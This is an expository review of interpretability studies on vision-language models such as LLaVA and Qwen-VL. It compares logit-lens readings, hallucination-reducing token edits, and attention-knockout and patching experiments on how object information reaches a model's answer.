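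In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier at each layer to detect COCO's 80 object categories from the visual tokens. Its performance declined in the middle-to-late layers, roughly where the logit lens does best. If the decline is general, a rising lens score means that the information is moving into a format the unembedding matrix can read, not that there is more of it.

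### How reliable is the 68%?

LatentLens depends on an AI judge, GPT-5, which looked at the image with the patch marked and decided whether any of the top five words was related to it. The standard was generous, because a word could name something visible in the patch, an associated idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the accepted words named something in the patch itself. The judge agreed with human annotators in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. After 100 training steps, when an adapter had learned almost nothing, about 12% of tokens passed, which gives a rough indication of how many pass by chance.

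The score also depends on how researchers compute similarity. LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen2-VL-7B averaged between 55% and 62% across layers, but two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, reached only 33–35%. In a correction of November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced the sharpest drops, in these two and in Qwen2-VL-7B, to "hub neighbours", a few stored text vectors that were the nearest match for most visual tokens whatever the image showed. Rescaling each dimension of the visual and text vectors separately removed the hubs, and the three models then stayed at roughly 50–80% in all layers. The correction strengthens the claim that visual tokens are readable in all layers. It also shows that a low score can be a fault of the measurement, the same objection Krojer and colleagues raise against the logit lens.

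A more serious gap is that Krojer and colleagues report no causal test of whether the model uses the content LatentLens finds. They tried erasing interpretable and uninterpretable tokens to compare the damage, but considered the results too preliminary to publish.

Their training experiments help explain Neo's surprise. Replacing the three-layer adapter with a single linear layer barely changed how many tokens were interpretable. Training the adapter to classify whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, instead of to write captions, cut the share of interpretable tokens by 34 percentage points. Training on captioning seems to be enough to make visual tokens resemble language.

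### Editing out hallucinations

Jiang and colleagues went beyond reading the tokens and edited them. Their method, ProjectAway, takes a vector t for an object's name from the language model and subtracts it from every visual token k that points partly in the same direction:

k' = k − α (k·t / ‖t‖²) t, if k·t > 0

With α = 1, this removes exactly the part of k that lies along t. Jiang and colleagues edited layer 19 of LLaVA with α = 3.5. This reverses that part and makes it 2.5 times as large, so the edit pushes the tokens away from the word rather than only removing the word from them.

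When they applied it to one object at a time, 86.0% of hallucinated objects disappeared from LLaVA's captions, but only 6.9% of real ones did. Jiang and colleagues conclude that hallucinated objects have a weaker presence in the visual tokens. The result also limits how literally one can take the idea that visual tokens turn into words. If LLaVA recognised a dog mainly through the "dog" direction in its late visual tokens, reversing that direction should usually have removed the dog. Either other directions carry enough information, or the text positions had already received it before layer 19. (The researchers also tuned the settings to remove hallucinations without losing real objects, so a harsher edit might have removed more of both.)

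In practice, nobody tells the model which objects it has hallucinated, so Jiang and colleagues flagged objects with low internal confidence and edited those out. On 500 images, this left LLaVA with 444 hallucinated objects, 23.8% fewer than the 583 it produced with beam search, a decoding method that tracks several candidate captions at once. InstructBLIP's fell by 25.7%. LLaVA's reduction is smaller against other baselines. Greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest next word, gave 532 hallucinated objects, and an existing method called OPERA gave 462, so the improvement over OPERA is only about 4%.

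A small informal test from July 2026 suggests why the lens can catch errors that the answer doesn't reveal. LLaVA 1.5 7B answered "yes" to questions about an absent object, such as a lamp, on all 39 images. It also answered "yes" every time the object was present, an extreme case of the habit that Schaumlöffel and colleagues had observed. Yet in the logit lens, words for objects in the picture typically ranked around 11th of 32,000, while words for absent objects ranked around 282nd or lower. When the question offered a choice between the absent object and the real one, the model gave the exact right word in 75 of 78 cases. The visual tokens held the evidence, and the yes/no answer ignored it. (In this test the question came before the image, so it could influence the visual tokens.)

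Other researchers have tried to make visual tokens more like text in general, or less like it. Saini and colleagues argue that VLMs make visual tokens too similar to text. They computed the main directions along which the embeddings of caption text vary and removed these from the visual tokens. In LLaVA 1.5 7B, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 52.8% to 45.6%. The share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 77.9% to 75.1%, so part of the improvement may come from the model naming fewer objects. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hallucinations fell without a drop in the share of real objects mentioned.

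Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, instead train visual tokens to be more word-like. They noticed that maps made with the logit lens often work poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. Their remedy is an extra training loss, applied at the last layer:

L = −(average of log p(v | h_s) over patches s inside the object's box) − (average of log(1 − p(v | h_s)) over patches s outside it)

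Here v is the object's word. The loss is small when the word is likely at patches on the object and unlikely everywhere else. The researchers add half of this loss to the usual next-word loss during fine-tuning. They report sharper maps, better grounding and fewer hallucinations in LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with no drop in question-answering performance.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki blame the poor maps on visual information leaking into the text tokens as attention mixes the two. That is doubtful for the image-first prompts they describe, because the causal mask lets later text copy information from a visual token but not change that token. Their other explanation, that next-word training does little to reward keeping a patch's content readable at the last layer, is more convincing. One would also expect sharper maps after training with their loss, since it directly rewards them, so the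 improvement is weak evidence of how an ordinary VLM represents images.

Saini and colleagues reduce hallucinations by making visual tokens less like text, removing directions that captions have in common whatever they describe. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also reduce hallucinations, but by making visual tokens more like words, strengthening the word for a particular object at its own location. These results are compatible because a visual token can become less like captions in general and still resemble the word for the object it represents.

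## How object information reaches the answer

When the question is "What is on the truck?", the information about the dog starts at the dog's own visual tokens, and attention has to carry it to the last token position, the "a" of "It is a". It could travel in three ways:

- the direct route, where the last position attends to the object tokens;
- the visual-summary route, where other visual tokens collect information from across the image and the last position attends to those;
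- the text route, where the words of the question absorb information from the image and the last position attends to the words.

Neo and colleagues conclude that LLaVA names objects by the direct route, in its middle to late layers. They show that some answers depend on this route, but most stay the same without it. They didn't test the text route.

### Attention knockout on one question

To test the direct route on this question, the researchers run the model normally except that, in a chosen window of layers, the final "a" cannot attend to the dog's tokens. They do this with the causal mask M. With r as the position of the "a" and c as the position of any of the dog's tokens, they set

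M_rc = −∞

in every attention head of every layer in the window. This brings the dog's weights to zero, and the others grow to keep the total at one. If the "a" had given a weight of 0.5 to the dog, 0.3 to the truck and 0.2 to the question, the new weights are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The researchers then check whether the model still answers "dog".

All other connections stay open, so the word "truck" can still attend to the dog, and the "a" can still attend to "truck". A wrong answer after the block is evidence that the model needed the direct connection. If the model still answers correctly, the information may have taken another path.

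Neo and colleagues did this in LLaVA 1.5 with 100 questions they picked by hand. The table gives performance relative to the unmodified model, so 1.00 means no harm and 0.00 means every answer became wrong.

| Tokens blocked from the last position | Layers 1–10 | Layers 5–14 | Layers 11–20 | Layers 15–24 | Layers 21–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
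| Object + 1 buffer | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Object + 2 buffer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| All visual tokens except object + 1 buffer | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Blocking the object and a one-token buffer has no effect in the early layers and does the most damage in layers 15–24. If LLaVA initially answered 90 of the questions correctly, as the erasure scores suggest, then 0.01 is about one question, and the results for layers 15–24 and layers 21–31 differ by only about six questions. The results are better evidence that LLaVA draws on object information from the middle layers onward than that it does so at any exact location. Blocking also did the most damage in the middle to late layers of LLaVA-Phi-3, where Neo and colleagues moved a ten-layer window through the network.

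The rest of the image matters at a different stage. Blocking all the other visual tokens leaves 0.88 in layers 1–10 but 1.00 in layers 5–14, so the damage depends on the first four layers. Neo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model processes the wider context early. They may be right, but blocking hundreds of tokens at once also inflates the remaining attention weights far more than blocking a few dozen. The study did not run a control for this experiment that blocked equal numbers of random tokens, which would have separated the two effects.

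According to the abstract, the model extracts object information from "refined" visual tokens, meaning tokens that have become word-like. The timing fits this poorly, because in the logit lens the tokens matched object words best at layer 25.7 on average, after the layers where blocking attention does the most harm. Much of the information seems to be extracted before the tokens are most word-like, and attention knockout can't show what format the information had when it moved.

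### How much arrives by other routes

Blocking the last position from attending to the object tokens and a one-token buffer in every layer eliminated only 33% of the correct answers. On the same questions, erasing those tokens eliminated 86.67%. It is therefore unlikely that the correct answers that survive blocking depend mainly on the last position getting information about the object from visual tokens further away.

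Out of 90 questions, the model fails about 78 when those tokens are replaced with average ones, but only about 30 when the last position is blocked from attending to them. So in at least 48 cases, the model needed the information in those tokens but could get it to the answer without the last position attending to them. The true number may be slightly lower if the average tokens themselves misled the model. Widening the block to a two-token buffer makes no difference, so the information doesn't seem to pass through the immediate neighbours either.

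The direct route could still be important in normal use, because a model that usually reads the dog directly might switch to a different route when it has to. But the abstract states the direct route as a finding, and the numbers fit better with the more cautious wording in the paper's conclusion, which says only that VLMs "may" extract object information this way.

### What Basu and colleagues claimed

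To test one version of the visual-summary route, Neo and colleagues blocked the last row of visual tokens, 24 in all, from attending to the rest of the image. Performance stayed at 1.00 whether they blocked this attention in any single window of layers or in all layers, and the effect in LLaVA-Phi-3 was also minimal. They present this result as contrary to a suggestion by Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*. Elsewhere, they credit the same study with the idea that the model summarises the image in text tokens.

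Both attributions have a basis, because Basu and colleagues describe a path that runs through both visual and text tokens. Using factual questions about pictures, such as "Which city is this building located in?" with a photograph of the Space Needle, they measured how much each token contributes to another through attention. In LLaVA's first attention layer, the largest contributions to the words "this building" came from roughly the last 36 of the 576 visual tokens. In layers 16 and 17, those words then contributed strongly to the final position of the prompt, where the model produces "Seattle".

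Neo and colleagues only hypothesise that the late visual tokens summarise the image, and they leave this to future work. They suggest that the summary may contain what is relevant to the question, but when the image comes before the question in the prompt, the visual tokens cannot depend on the question.

The last-row test doesn't settle the rest. It covers only about two-thirds of the tokens that Basu and colleagues identified. More importantly, it stops these tokens from collecting information inside the language model, whereas the transfer they observed happens in the first attention layer. Any summary the tokens hold at that point must have come from the image encoder, and Neo's block leaves it intact. The test does rule out a summary that the language model gathers in the last row and then needs for naming an object. Testing the original hypothesis would require blocking the question's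 attention to the late visual tokens, or erasing those tokens.

Causal evidence supports the textual link, but less directly than it appears to. Basu and colleagues replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so the model could answer without the picture, then copied activations from the normal run into the altered one to see which restored "Seattle". Those from layers 1–4 had the strongest effect. Some early effect is expected because restoring early activations at the replaced words partly undoes the replacement. However, the same method identified layers 4–7 in the text-only LLaMA, so the difference between the models still needs an explanation.

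In layers 16 and 17, the strength of the step from the question to the final position only weakly predicted whether LLaVA would answer correctly. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model's own confidence in its answer scored 0.76.

### Evidence for the text route

The text route got a direct test from Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They used attention knockout on six types of question, with an average of about 920 image-question pairs each. Most of their reported results are for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, which has 40 layers, and they blocked nine layers at a time. Instead of counting wrong answers, they measured the relative change in the right answer's probability:

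change = (p₂ − p₁) / p₁ × 100%

Here p₁ is the probability before the block and p₂ the probability after it.

Blocking the last position from the image made almost no difference. Blocking that position from the question in the middle layers cut the probability by up to about 30% on questions such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" Blocking the question from the image had the largest effect. It cut the probability by about 60% on average in roughly the first four layers, and by about 21% around layer 10 in four of the six question types.

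Zhang and colleagues then separated the patches showing the objects mentioned in the question from all the others. Blocking the other patches caused most of the early drop, and blocking the object patches caused most of the later one. They conclude that the question's words first take in general information about the image and then the details relevant to the question. In Neo's table, the wider image also matters in the first layers and the object later, although Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the last position rather than from the question.

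Zhang and colleagues may have found so little direct reading because of the questions they used. Three of their six question types offer the model two answers to choose from, and all six name the objects. When a question names a door, the word "door" can attend to the door in the image and pick up what it is made of. In "What is on the truck?", no word stands for the dog. Zhang and colleagues saw slight direct flow in only one type, an open question about an attribute, such as "In which part of the image is the dog?" A difference in measurement can't explain their result. They measured the answer's probability, which can fall a long way before the answer changes, so their measure should be the more sensitive one.

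Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found evidence for both routes within one task. They asked InternVL2-76B, a much larger VLM, to "describe the image" for 80 COCO photographs, and repeated the analysis with LLaVA 1.5 7B. They used GPT-4 to compare the objects in the normal description with those in the description produced after a knockout. They scored the match with F1, which combines the share of the original objects that survive with the share of the new description's objects that were in the original. A perfect match scores 1, but noise in the judging kept the score at about 0.8 even when a knockout had little effect.

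When the words of the answer could not attend to the image in any layer, F1 was still 0.4. The model could name a cat and a sink, for instance, but left out the toothpaste. When the words "describe the image" could not attend to the image, F1 was zero, even though the words of the answer could still attend to it in every layer.

The second result may not show that everything passes through the text, because the model apologised and replied that it could not describe images. It may need the text positions to register that there is an image before it starts describing one, even if they don't carry the information about the cat.

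Another experiment suggests that the text positions hold little information about particular objects. Kaduri and colleagues had InternVL2 answer new yes/no questions using only the hidden states of the prompt "describe the image". It scored 56.67% on whether an object was present, compared with 98.33% with the full image and 50% for guessing. Adding back the 5% of image tokens that had received the most attention raised the score to 91.66%.

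Kaduri and colleagues think the model reads such small details directly. For 231 objects that disappeared under the knockout, they checked where the model had attended when it generated the corresponding words in the normal description. In the middle layers, attention peaked on the object or within one token of it in almost 73% of cases, and LLaVA showed a similar trend. Attention maps alone don't prove that the model used the information at those positions, but together with the knockout they are good evidence for direct reading.

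### Swapping information instead of blocking it

A knockout reveals whether a model can manage without a connection. To find out which connection it normally uses, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, relied mainly on causal patching. They ran a model on two images with the same question, such as "What is the person holding?", where one image shows a banana and the other a frisbee. Then they copied the hidden states of one group of tokens from the frisbee run into the banana run. If the answer became "frisbee", the model was using the information in those tokens. They scored the change as

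restoration = (P(frisbee after patching) − P(frisbee | banana image)) / (P(frisbee | frisbee image) − P(frisbee | banana image))

which is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it has the full effect of changing the image.

To test recognition in photographs, Salazar and colleagues used Neo's questions, with the answer again beginning "It is a". When they patched every word of the question in every layer of their main model, the newer VLM Qwen3-VL-4B, 59 of 61 answers still followed the image tokens. In two larger versions of the model, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, every answer did.

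The patch didn't include the special tokens that mark the speakers' turns, so the information could in theory have passed through them. But patching the image tokens at a single layer still had an effect deep in the network, which would not happen if the information had already moved elsewhere. This result is the best evidence for Neo's claim, and the method behind it leaves the connections intact.

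Information about spatial relations reached the answer mainly through the text route. When the question was where one object is in relation to another, 91.4% of 959 answers on photographs followed the patched words. For the position of a single object, Qwen3-VL used the direct route on drawings of one shape and the text route on photographs. Adding "Answer only with" and a list of options to the prompt moved much of the recognition task into the text route, while rewording the question did not. The options may therefore partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found the text route so dominant.

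Salazar and colleagues also found that the text route works as a backup. They gave the model an image of random noise but inserted the question's hidden states from a normal run. On Neo's questions, the model chose the right object from 22 candidates 81.9% of the time, compared with 9.6% without an image. The question's hidden states therefore contained the object's identity, even though the model does not normally use it there. When they blocked the last position from attending to any part of the image in every layer, accuracy on these questions rose by 1.4 points.

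This could explain why so many of LLaVA's answers stayed correct under Neo's block. It also makes a knockout a poor measure of how much a model uses the direct route, because a backup makes up for the blocked route.

LLaVA 1.5 7B is harder to explain. Under patching, it showed the same overall pattern as Qwen3-VL, with direct reading for recognition. But when it had to name a shape in a drawing, blocking the direct route lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points, while blocking the question's access to the image lowered it by 75.5 points to 24.5%, the same as its score without an image. If the text route were only a backup, accuracy should have stayed high while the direct route was open.

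This may be because the two methods detect different things. Patching reveals only information that differs between the two images, such as whether the shape is a circle or a square. A knockout also removes what the images have in common, including the information that there is an image with a shape in it. LLaVA may need that general information at the question's positions to look up the shape directly, much as InternVL2 apparently needed it to describe a picture. Salazar and colleagues didn't test this, and none of these studies blocked the text route in LLaVA on Neo's own questions.

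### Why LLaVA's critical layers differ between studies

Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that LLaVA takes in object information earlier than Neo's results suggest. They stopped all tokens after the image, including the question and the answer, from attending to the object tokens, four layers at a time. Performance fell most when they blocked the early to middle layers and hardly changed when they blocked later ones. In InternVL3.5 the critical layers were the middle to late ones, so the timing also depends on the model.

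They then looked for the attention heads responsible. For 50 images they ran the model on the original and on a copy with the object painted out, and inserted the output of one head at a time from the original run into the other. The mediation fraction measures how much of the difference a head closes:

MF = (P_base − P_patched) / (P_base − P_source)

P is the model's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the right answer a lower probability. The source is the original image, and the base is the copy without the object. Most heads with any effect were in layers 11–16 in LLaVA and layers 16–22 in InternVL.

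The layers differ less from Neo's than they seem to, because the two studies blocked different positions. Neo and colleagues blocked object information from reaching only the last position, while Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked it from reaching every position that could receive it, so their test detects when the information first leaves the object tokens. If the information enters the question's words by about layer 16 and then moves to the last position, as Basu and colleagues observed in layers 16 and 17, only Schaumlöffel's test will detect the earlier step.

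The prompts also favour the text route. For the knockout, Schaumlöffel and colleagues used their task of listing objects from COCO's categories. Prompts of this kind shifted recognition into the text in Salazar's experiments. For the attention heads, they asked "Is there a dog in the image?" or the equivalent for another object. Both prompts contain the object's name, which can attend to the image before the model starts to answer.

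In the late layers, Neo and colleagues still found some loss, while Schaumlöffel and colleagues found little. The difference is probably partly due to the size of the block. Neo's late window has eleven layers rather than four, and the loss there is only 7% without a buffer. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that wider windows did more damage, while blocking a single layer barely affected classification. LLaVA seems to collect information about an object over several layers, so it can still do so in the unblocked layers when the block is narrow.

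LLaVA uses some of the same attention heads to name objects and to locate them. Only two heads are among the ten most important for both tasks, but when Schaumlöffel and colleagues switched off the heads that matter for classification, LLaVA also became much worse at drawing boxes around objects. Switching off unimportant heads had little effect. The researchers infer that the model first identifies an object and then works out where its edges are.
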